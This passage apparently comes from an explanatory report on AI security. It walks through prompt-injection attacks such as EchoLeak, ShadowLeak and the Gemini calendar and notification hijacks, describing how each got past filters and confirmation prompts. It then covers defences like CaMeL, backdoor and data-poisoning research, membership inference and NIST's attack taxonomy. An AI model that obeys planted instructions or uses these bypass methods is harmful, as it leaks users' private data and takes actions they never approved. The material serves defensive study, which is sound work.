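3. The model takes on a second goal, which is to summarise the user's private meetings for a particular day.
4. It calls the calendar tool, creates a new event and writes the summary in the description. The user sees only a harmless reply.
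5. In many company calendars, the attacker can see the new event and read the summary.

The calendar accepted an invitation, the assistant read it, and the calendar tool created an event, just as each was designed to do. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it privately.

The leak also needed three things at once, which Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. An assistant that reads private meetings but never sees outside invitations is safe from this attack, and so is one that reads both but can't write anything an outsider can see. Permissions therefore have to be judged together, because an assistant with the other two permissions can leak private data just by creating a calendar event that an outsider can read.

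### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal that material by sending an employee one email. They named the attack EchoLeak, and the public register of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak* from the researchers' account.

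The attack had to get past several safeguards in Copilot. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, so the researchers worded the email as an ordinary business request to its human reader. When the employee later asked Copilot about confidential work, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. The planted text made Copilot put the sensitive details into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but it missed links written in an alternative format.

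The employee would still have had to click on the link, so the researchers instead used the address of an image, which the chat window fetches automatically. Microsoft had also blocked images from unknown websites, but a Microsoft Teams service was on the approved list and would fetch any address it received. The request went through Teams to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. The employee would have seen, at most, a broken image.

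Only the classifier dealt with the AI part of the problem. The link filter, the image loading and the approved list failed because of faults in ordinary web software, which engineers can fix as definitively as Fiat Chrysler fixed the Jeep. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and customers did not have to do anything. The repair closed this route for data to leave Copilot, but it did not give the model a way to tell the contents of an email from what its user wants.

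Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the industry's usual severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), both entries describe an attack over the network that needs no privileges and no action by the user, so the scores reflect different judgements of the same facts. Microsoft reported no known cases of the flaw being exploited against customers.

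Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system. "Real-world" here means only that researchers attacked a commercial product, since nobody has identified a victim. Willison saw EchoLeak as an extended version of the data thefts that researchers had already demonstrated in about a dozen products.

A related attack on ChatGPT, called ShadowLeak, shows why victims would be hard to find. ChatGPT's Deep Research feature could read a user's Gmail account and browse the web. A crafted email made it search for sensitive messages and put their contents in the web address it used to visit the attacker's site. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. In attacks of this type, often only the company that runs the assistant can look for evidence. OpenAI fixed the flaw in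 August 2025, and again there was no evidence of a campaign against the public.

### The Gemini calendar study

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, applied the same method in the home. They attacked Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant by putting instructions in the titles of calendar invitations, the subject lines of emails and the names of shared files. They used only their own accounts. An attacker would need the victim's email address and, if the victim had chosen strict calendar settings, some earlier contact with them.

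In Gemini, a central model called the orchestrator plans each task and calls on other agents to handle the calendar, email or household devices. Only the orchestrator can start another agent, a rule meant to prevent a bad calendar entry from reaching the smart home. But the orchestrator receives whatever the calendar agent returns, including the title of the invitation. The researchers wrote their instructions to take effect later, when the user made a routine reply such as thanking the assistant. The orchestrator then started the home agent itself, as the rule allowed.

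The study rates each result by its impact on the user and how easily an attacker could achieve it. The ratings show that the possible harm grows with the assistant's permissions.

| What the assistant could do | What the planted text made it do | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the user | Promote an investment | Medium |
| Answer the user | Read out abuse | High |
| Change the calendar | Delete an event | Medium |
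| Control household devices | Turn on the lights or the boiler | High |
| Control household devices | Open the windows | Critical |
| Open web addresses | Reveal the user's location | High |
| Open web addresses | Send out the titles of meetings | Very high |
| Open web addresses and read email | Send out the subject of an email | Critical |
| Start other apps | Join a Zoom call and stream video of the user | Critical |

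Harm does not always rise with the assistant's permissions. The study rates abuse read aloud higher than a deleted meeting, and it rates phishing "very high" although the assistant only has to display a link. However, phishing depends on the user typing in a password or card number, while an assistant with more permissions can do damage without the user's help.

Nassi and colleagues conclude that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but they list only 10 of 14 in that range, which is 71%. They also count two threats that they did not fully demonstrate. One is that an attacker could plant lasting disinformation in Gemini's memory, which they took from someone else's blog post. The other is that the attack could spread by email like a worm, which they inferred because they had succeeded in stealing email data.

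The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect planted instructions. Google says it deployed these to all users before the study came out. The researchers had filmed the attacks working on Google's own products, but Google's statement calls the techniques "theoretical". No victims are known from this research.

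The authors also estimate how much a full set of defences would help. They score each attack from 0 to 3 on six factors, such as the equipment and skill it requires, and average the scores. Without defences, most of the attacks average 2.5, which they rate as "very likely". With the defences, they expect an attacker to need AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors and months of preparation. The average then falls to 1.17, or "unlikely", and no threat is above medium risk.

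The paper's estimate is fragile. The category "unlikely" ends at 1.2, so one extra point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and move the worst threats back to "high".

### Notifications and in-car assistants

Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) describes how Yair also hijacked Gemini on Android phones with ordinary notifications, despite Google's newer defences. Gemini can read incoming messages aloud, so anyone who could send the user a text, WhatsApp or Slack message could give Gemini instructions. According to Rambler's *Gemini на Android можно было обмануть через обычное уведомление*, Yair reported this to Google on 17 August 2025, the same month that the calendar study appeared.

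The attack got past the confirmation requests by making the assistant speak a harmless sentence aloud while it showed the real request on the screen in another language or hid it in a link. A user who said yes to the spoken sentence authorised the real request. In demonstrations, the attack controlled household devices, started a Zoom call and planted false facts in Gemini's long-term memory. Google has since fixed the problem on its servers, and Mondo's *Noćna mora na Androidu* reports no evidence that criminals ever used the attack.

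A spoken confirmation is weakest when the user can't look at the screen, as when driving. Rambler gives the example of a driver who hears a fake message, apparently from a real contact, saying that the boss wants some documents uploaded to a certain folder. Gemini already works in cars, through a connected phone or the vehicle's own software. It can make calls, send texts, start navigation and play music, according to Google's *Chat with Gemini in your car*. *DriveSafe* (2026) lists Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Tesla, Renault, General Motors and Volkswagen among the companies that have put generative AI into their cars' assistants or are working on it.

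Researchers at BMW and the Technical University of Munich have analysed how attackers might exploit such assistants. ZDNet Korea's *BMW·벤츠 AI 비서, 해커 손에 차량 제어권 넘긴다* summarises their work under a headline claiming that the assistants hand control of the car to hackers. However, the functions the article names are air conditioning, windows, lights, navigation and booking services. It does not mention steering or brakes, or describe an attack on a production car.

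The more plausible danger is distraction. A planted message could make the assistant announce that the engine is about to fail, and a frightened driver might brake hard. The article also cites research in which drivers' attention remained impaired for up to 27 seconds after they finished talking to a voice assistant, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel 750 metres.

### Planted text in actual use

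Outside research, most planted text so far has had modest aims. In February 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to get themselves into the memory of users' assistants. In July, a man suing a medical practice in Connecticut scattered tiny white text through a court filing, asking any AI that processed it to agree with him, and the court sanctioned him.

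Large companies have used the technique too. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud said in December that it would stop sending AI agents prompts to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions. It had sent them as part of its anti-abuse measures.

Some attackers appear to have more serious aims. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google counted 32% more malicious instructions in its scans of the public web in February 2026 than in November 2025. The security company Forcepoint found a page with complete details of a PayPal transaction, aimed at agents that can make payments. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, and the article does not mention any agent that paid.

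The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, again ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language models in August 2026, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds*. The ranking reflects how hard the attack is to prevent and the harm it could do, more than the harm already recorded. That seems reasonable while companies are still giving their assistants more permissions, but nobody can yet say how much damage indirect injection causes in a year.

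### Defences that depend on the model

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the defences by whether they act in the model, in its input or in the surrounding system. The first two groups are easier to add to an existing product, but they give no firm guarantee because they generally depend on behaviour that a model has learned.

Developers can train a model to give instructions from the developer and user priority over anything in a retrieved document. This makes many attacks fail without restricting what the assistant can do. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026), summarising a report by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, notes that studies have found such training insufficient on its own. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training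 on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated in different words.

A filter checks text before it reaches the model. Some filters reject suspicious documents, while others use a separate model to remove only the planted instructions. EchoLeak got past a filter because its email resembled normal business correspondence. David C warns particularly against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. An attacker who knows the filter can also keep rewording until something gets through, so testing a filter against a fixed set of attacks may overstate how well it works.

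Marking retrieved text takes fewer resources. The software can put the text between labels, encode it so that it looks different from the instructions, or repeat the user's request after it. Microsoft found that marking made injection harder. But the marks are still part of the same stream of tokens, and they may not affect the model's output.

A defence that stops only some attacks has some value if the attack is hard to repeat, but most injections are easy to repeat. Suppose a defence lets one attempt in 50 through, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. An attacker who sends 100 emails then has an 87% chance of at least one success.

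### Limiting what a deceived assistant can do

Software outside the model can enforce limits that do not depend on how the model interprets a sentence. David C recommends such limits as the main protection. He cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and another programmer that when a model processes someone's text, its permissions should drop to what that person would be allowed. A company would not let a stranger search its files or send email in an employee's name, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email should lose those powers until it has finished with that email.

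Such limits make an assistant less useful to people who want it to read their email and act on it. Reddy and Gujral describe a similar trade-off with Copilot. Microsoft reportedly offers an option to keep outside messages away from it, but it may then miss relevant information. Limits also have to cover the right resources. Microsoft's MXC framework, announced in 2026, can confine an agent to chosen files or run it in a virtual machine, but Hackaday points out that this does little to protect a user whose agent still has full access to their email account.

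CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, aims to preserve more of the assistant's usefulness. It builds on Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models. Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. A planning model receives this request but never the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to the colleague. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but it has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program step by step.

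If the notes contain an instruction to send everything to an outsider, the second model may follow it and write a strange summary, but it cannot add a step to the program, which was finished before anyone opened the notes. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the injection can only alter the value stored in a variable. CaMeL also labels each value with its source and permitted readers. Before a tool runs, the software checks these labels against a policy. This check can stop private data from going to the wrong address even when the plan includes sending an email.

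This is close to a parameterised query, with the program as the command and the notes filling a gap in it. David C's claim about the model still holds, because the model that reads the notes is as easy to deceive as any other. The software around the model separates the command from the notes. David C cites CaMeL among the first major publications on protecting systems through design.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL agents working together can leak data even when each agent follows CaMeL's rules. In their test, an orchestrator queried a database agent for information about job applicants, then directed a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents correctly handled it as untrusted data. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated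 the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent's planning model therefore read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. They compared the designs on a set of multi-agent tasks, using five language models. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. At these rates, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once without CaMeL, and about a 2% chance with CaMeL in each agent.

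The 0.2% figure probably understates the danger, because the leak to the notification agent shows that an attacker who knows about the gap can target it. The researchers also ran CaMeL without any data policies, so these figures measure only how well it protects the choice of actions.

These designs make the assistant less useful. A planner that can't read an email can't carry out a request to follow the instructions in it, and it may write a poor program if it guesses wrongly what a document contains. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that in earlier tests on single agents, CaMeL was much more secure than marking text or repeating the request, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, but the loss tended to shrink with more capable models and was modest for the strongest. This is encouraging for the approach, since better models write better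 plans, whereas it is not clear that they are harder to deceive.

No such design protects the content of an answer. If a web page causes the reading model to write a false summary, the user will receive it, and a driver could still hear an invented warning about the engine. A developer can prevent an assistant that reads messages aloud from also opening the windows, but David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for uses in which even a false sentence would be dangerous.

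## Attacks on training data, model files and private information

A planted email affects an assistant only while the email, or a memory of it, is part of the model's input. Text that an attacker gets into the training data can change the model itself, and deleting the text after training does not undo the change. Other attackers query the model to copy it or to learn about its training data.

### What the attacker controls and when it shows

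The crudest kind of poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning, makes a model worse at everything. In an early experiment on spam filters, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block genuine messages. Developers can usually detect this kind of poisoning easily by measuring the model's accuracy.

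Targeted poisoning changes a model's answer for only a few inputs that the attacker has picked in advance. An attacker who controls the labels can add mislabelled examples to the training data. Often someone else assigns the labels, as when a person uploads a file to a malware-scanning service and antivirus software classifies it. In that case, the attacker has to craft correctly labelled examples that still push the model towards the wrong answer. The developer's tests are unlikely to include the chosen inputs, so they will probably miss the error.

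In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a model's training and later presents a trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a backdoor into a road-sign detector. They started with 8,612 images of US traffic signs, pasted a small yellow square onto copies of some stop signs and labelled those copies as speed-limit signs. They then trained the detector as normal. They also made two other versions, one with a picture of a bomb as the trigger and one with a picture of a flower.

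The three detectors classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs carrying the trigger as speed limits. On clean signs their average accuracy was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor, so a buyer who checked only the average might have accepted any of them. Checking each type of sign separately would have revealed more about the bomb version, which had an accuracy of 76.3% on speed-limit signs instead of 88.3%. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

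Eykholt's team needed a computer search to design their stickers because they had to find a weakness in a model that nobody had tampered with. Gu's team could choose almost any sticker because they had trained the model to respond to it, which required access to the training process.

### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with a teenage persona, on Twitter. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Users set out to make Tay offensive. It posted racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. Vassilev and colleagues list the attack on Tay as the first real-world poisoning attack and say that the chatbot updated in real time from its conversations.

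A developer who trains a model on a fixed dataset can filter the data beforehand and test the model before release. Learning live from users leaves no time for these checks. Tay's users could see within minutes what worked and do more of it. They needed only a Twitter account, whereas the attacker in Gu's paper had to control the training.

Poisoning may not be the right word for everything Tay posted. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a "specific vulnerability", but The Next Web (2016) noted that the company did not explain what it was. Engadget's *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* (2016) described it as a weakness that made Tay repeat vile statements. If Tay only repeated what a user had just typed, the model did not have to change, and the attack was closer to direct prompt injection. Poisoning would cover offensive messages that Tay had picked up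 from earlier conversations. Microsoft's public account does not give the number of posts of each kind.

Two other cases from Vassilev and colleagues fit the term better. Both involve systems that kept learning from data that strangers sent them. Attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to change what its spam filter would later accept. Others submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-analysis service, which then misclassified that family.

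### The 250-document study

Most chatbots learn from text that developers have collected, much of it from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, so large models seemed hard to poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Repeats and variations brought the total to 72 models. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000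 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in every size of model by the end of training, and with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poisoned text to learn the attack, however much clean text comes in between.

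Gibberish is a nuisance that users would notice. The team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They also resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from a half-finished version and gave it a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They tested harmful behaviour only in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant. There, poisoned examples taught Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer dangerous requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But an attacker who can edit fine-tuning data already has much better access than someone who publishes web pages.

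The study therefore does not show that 250 web pages could make a finished chatbot help with a crime. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training, and they call earlier findings inconclusive. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Planting more complicated behaviour may take more examples, and 250 may not be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

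An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that developers filter what they collect and may remove the poison. It also notes that earlier work looked at sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern collection. The paper follows text injected into ordinary web pages through crawling and filtering. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites Graf and colleagues, who showed that such text can enter realistic pipelines. It also cites a method in which the trigger never appears in the training data, so a search for suspicious phrases would not find it. Earlier backdoors in agents could leak users' stored data through the agents' tools, but the attacker needed access to a later stage of training or deployment.

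### From supplier to product

Few companies train every model they use from scratch. Suppose a carmaker wants its cars to recognise Swedish road signs. Its supplier downloads a model trained on American signs, retrains the last few layers on Swedish ones and delivers the result. The carmaker tests it on clean images and installs it.

Gu's team tried this with one of their backdoored detectors. They kept the layers that pick out shapes and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The new model was slightly more accurate on clean signs than one derived from a detector without the backdoor, at 74.9% compared with 72.7%. On signs with the yellow square, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other model. When the attacker first amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger by a factor of 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the square and 68.3% on clean signs. Only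 the first trainer had to be dishonest for the backdoor to carry over. Vassilev and colleagues report that backdoors in language models can also persist through fine-tuning and additional safety training.

Attackers can also replace a model file before users download it. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular source of trained models. An attacker could edit its public pages to point to a different file or break into the server that held the file. Many entries gave a hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if the file is altered, but 22 of the linked pages had none. For one popular model, the published hash did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments on the page mentioned the mismatch. Gu's team thought the developer had probably updated the model and forgotten to update the hash, but a malicious replacement would have produced the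 same mismatch.

### Why reading the weights is not like reading code

A backdoor in ordinary software might be a line of code that reports a speed limit whenever a yellow square is present. An auditor can find that line and question it. A neural network, by contrast, applies the same arithmetic to every image, and the condition exists only in the combined effect of a great many numbers. Gu and colleagues found neurons that became active only when the trigger was present, but they did so by comparing images with and without a trigger they already knew.

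Some detection tools search for a small pattern that reliably changes a model's answers. They generally assume that the trigger looks the same each time, but this assumption fails if the trigger is a style of wording or varies with the input. Another method trains a model to recognise backdoored models, but it needs thousands of models to learn from. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a proof that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. For example, to the training algorithm, a yellow square that predicts "speed limit" is the same kind of feature as an octagon that predicts "stop".

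*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors would defeat any practical detection method. In the paper's hypothetical example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it alter any application slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

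Their first result applies to any classifier, but only when the inspector can do no more than submit inputs and see the answers. The company adds a check based on digital signatures. The model treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature, and when the signature is valid, the check overrides the normal answer. Forging a valid signature without the key would take an infeasible amount of time, so no practical amount of testing will find an application that triggers the check. The proof assumes, as modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who examined the model's internals might still notice the check, because the method does not hide it there.

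The second result holds even if the inspector has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of network. One of them classifies an input x by the sign of this sum:

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer can instead draw the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but hides a secret vector k, for which every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the input then moves each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the answer. Telling these vectors from honestly drawn ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. The other network has a single hidden layer of a more common type, and its proof assumes instead that a faint pattern planted in random data is hard to find.

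Goldwasser and colleagues' conclusion that backdoors in classifiers are impossible to detect under standard assumptions is too broad for the models in today's products. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that their second proof needs a single layer with weights from a known random distribution, which a trained network with many layers does not have. Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to arbitrary networks, but their method uses a form of cryptographic scrambling that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds that Goldwasser's team did not analyse whether an outsider could fool the same model equally well without the key. If so, the backdoor would give its owner little extra power.

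The results still limit what a customer can conclude from a clean inspection. Retraining may not remove a backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to rebuild any network so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged. They suggest checking that the supplier ran the agreed training program honestly, including its choice of random numbers, because the second attack tampers only with those numbers. Randomised smoothing, described earlier for altered images, is another option, but it works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor.

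### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training set. If a hospital trained the model on patients with a rare disease, finding a person's record there reveals their diagnosis. The simplest method uses the model's loss on the record, since training reduces the loss on examples the model learns from. For a classifier, this loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

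Suppose the attacker uses the average loss on the training records, 0.10, as a threshold. For Anna's record, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98, so the loss is about 0.02 and the attacker guesses that she was in the training set. For Ben's record, the probability is 0.70 and the loss is about 0.36, so the attacker guesses that he wasn't.

The guess may be wrong, because Anna's record may simply be easy to classify. Suppose the rule flags 70% of the people in the training set and 40% of everyone else. If the attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the set, the rule flags 70 of those 100 and 3,960 others, so fewer than 2% of the people it flags were in the set. More careful attackers train several comparison models, known as shadow models, some on data that includes the record and some on data that doesn't. They can then judge whether the loss is low for that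 particular record.

Training-data extraction recovers the content a model was trained on. Researchers attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by prompting it with many different openings, collecting its output, and using membership inference to pick out passages it had memorised. Extraction works better when the attacker already knows part of a text. Other researchers recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles from language models by supplying one sentence and letting the model continue. Vassilev and colleagues say that larger models are more likely to reproduce training data exactly. They also report that some models revealed details such as email addresses at rates above 8%, but sometimes attributed them to the wrong person.

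### Copying a model to attack it

In model extraction, the attacker tries to copy the model, not its data. This is easy with the linear model from the discussion of altered images, which has 10,000 weighted inputs. If the attacker can see the model's score, they can set one input to 1 and all the others to 0, and the score will be that input's weight. Repeating this for every input takes 10,000 queries and gives the attacker the whole model. They then know which inputs to raise or lower to change its answer.

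An attacker preparing an altered road sign can build an approximate copy of the sign recogniser by showing it many images, recording its outputs and training a new network on those pairs. An exact copy is generally out of reach, and even an exact functional equivalent can be prohibitively hard to compute, but the attacker needs neither. The new network is a white box, meaning that the attacker can see its internal workings, and so can use it to search for a sticker pattern as Eykholt's team did. The attacker then tries the pattern on the real system and refines the copy if the pattern fails.

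Wang's team designed its stickers on public detectors, and few of them worked on real cars. Stickers designed on a copy of the car's detector, trained on the car's own outputs, should work better, but the team did not test this. Each trial in the Tencent experiments took at least a second, so collecting 100,000 outputs would take more than a day. A car that displays only the sign it recognised also reveals much less than one that reports a probability.

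Attackers can also extract part of a model. Carlini and colleagues used ordinary queries to recover the internal width of commercial language models and one of their layers. Other researchers have reconstructed simple networks from the electromagnetic signals that a chip gives off, but an attacker must be near the device to do this.

### Which defence addresses which attack

| Defence | Main attacks it addresses |
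|---|---|
| Data provenance and hashes | Replacing training data after publication |
| Model signing | Replacing a model file between supplier and customer |
| Data sanitisation | Availability poisoning, conspicuous backdoors, extraction of private details |
| Differential privacy | Membership inference, reconstruction of training records |
| Limits on queries | Model extraction |

Provenance records show where data came from and who has changed it. They matter for web data because some training sets are published as lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its content. If the publisher also provides a hash of each original page, the developer can reject the replacement. A hash can't detect poisoning that was already on the page when the publisher computed it.

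Anyone who can replace a downloadable file may also be able to replace the hash on its download page. A digital signature prevents this because making a new one requires the supplier's private key. Gu and colleagues recommended in 2017 that model repositories require signatures. But a signature shows only who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, so a signed model may still contain a backdoor, whether or not the supplier knows about it.

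Sanitisation means removing suspect examples before training. One early method adds examples one at a time and drops any that lower the model's accuracy. This suits availability poisoning but would miss Gu's stop signs, which barely affected accuracy on clean images. Other methods look for clusters of unusual examples. They work best when the poison is a fairly large part of the data, so they are poorly suited to poison that makes up only 0.00016% of the tokens. Developers can also remove personal details, such as addresses, so that the model can't reproduce them.

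Some defences guarantee a limit on the effect of poisoned data. A developer can divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. Each poisoned document then affects at most one vote. The correct answer would need a lead of more than 500 votes to be certain of surviving 250 poisoned documents, so the developer would have to train more than 500 models. That may be feasible for small image classifiers, but not for large language models.

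Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model, usually by adding noise during training. In its basic form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. The same factor limits membership inference: if ε is 0.1, a rule that wrongly flags 40% of outsiders can correctly flag at most about 44% of members, compared with 70% in the example above. A small ε reduces accuracy, so organisations often choose large values. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, which makes the factor about 330 million and the formal limit almost meaningless. The real leakage may be far lower, because the calculation assumes the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend measuring leakage as well, for instance by planting artificial records and checking whether they can be recovered.

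Researchers have also proposed differential privacy as a defence against targeted poisoning, because it limits the influence of any single record, including a poisoned one. The limit weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows. With an ε of 1, 250 poisoned documents could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e²⁵⁰, which is too large to be a useful limit. Differential privacy also gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model. To defend against extraction, a company can restrict the number of queries and watch for suspicious patterns, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers can get around both measures.

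## How NIST classifies attacks on AI systems

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2e2025, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. This separates attacks that can all make an AI system misbehave but that a security team has to look for in different places, such as stickers on a stop sign, a hidden sentence in an email and 250 poisoned training documents.

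Vassilev and colleagues drew the categories from published research, aiming to unify several earlier schemes. The literature is too large to catalogue completely, as one public archive held more than 11,354 papers on the subject from 2021 to July 2024. The team offers its terminology only as a starting point.

### The five dimensions

NIST divides its taxonomy by system type, with separate chapters for predictive and generative AI, because some attacks are specific to generative systems.

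An attack's life-cycle stage is either training or deployment. Often one company pretrains a generative model and another fine-tunes it, so a company that builds a product on someone else's model may suffer from an attack that happened before it had access to the model.

The attacker's goal is the property they want to violate, such as availability, integrity or privacy. NIST divides each goal into narrower objectives. Privacy attacks, for example, include membership inference, in which the attacker learns whether a particular record was in the training data, and property inference, in which the attacker learns something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of people in it with a sensitive attribute.

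Capabilities are what the attacker can control, and knowledge is what they know about the system. Someone who can read a model's source code but not change it may still know enough for a white-box attack. NIST's definition of white-box attacks also covers adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defences. A gray-box attacker might know a network's design but not its weights, or its weights but not its training data.

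NIST does not classify attacks by type of data. It counts lidar readings as a kind of image, so false lidar points and stickers on a sign can get the same classification. A carmaker has to record separately which sensor the attacker targeted.

### What an attacker can control

NIST lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive AI.

| Capability | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker can add or change training examples | Gu and colleagues' stop signs with a yellow square |
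| Model control | The attacker can change the model's parameters | A model file that someone altered before the customer downloaded it |
| Testing data control | The attacker can change the input to a finished model | Eykholt and colleagues' stickers |
| Label limit | The attacker can supply examples but not choose their labels | The ransomware samples sent to VirusTotal |
| Source code control | The attacker can change the training program or a library it uses | The dishonest choice of random numbers in Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor |
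| Query access | The attacker can submit inputs and see the answers | The Tencent team's search for a pattern that starts the wipers |

Unlike the other items on this list, the label limit restricts the attacker. NIST needs it to distinguish clean-label poisoning, in which someone else assigns the labels, from poisoning in which the attacker mislabels examples.

Some attacks need more than one capability. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the testing data. An attacker who controls the training code can use it to plant the backdoor instead of altering the training data.

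For generative AI, NIST lists four attacker capabilities: training data control, model control, query access and resource control. Resource control means that the attacker can change a document or web page that the model will read during use. Developers who publish a model's weights give model control to anyone who downloads them, and those who sell access to fine-tuning give customers some of that control. An attacker can then train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention.

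### Misuse as a goal

For generative AI, NIST adds "misuse enablement" to the attacker goals of violating availability, integrity or privacy. In misuse enablement, an attacker deliberately gets around technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use. NIST adds this goal because jailbreaks fit poorly under the other three. The attacker is usually the user, the system keeps running, and no private data has to leak. A jailbreak might count as an integrity violation, since the model does something its owner did not intend, but the people harmed are often outside the conversation.

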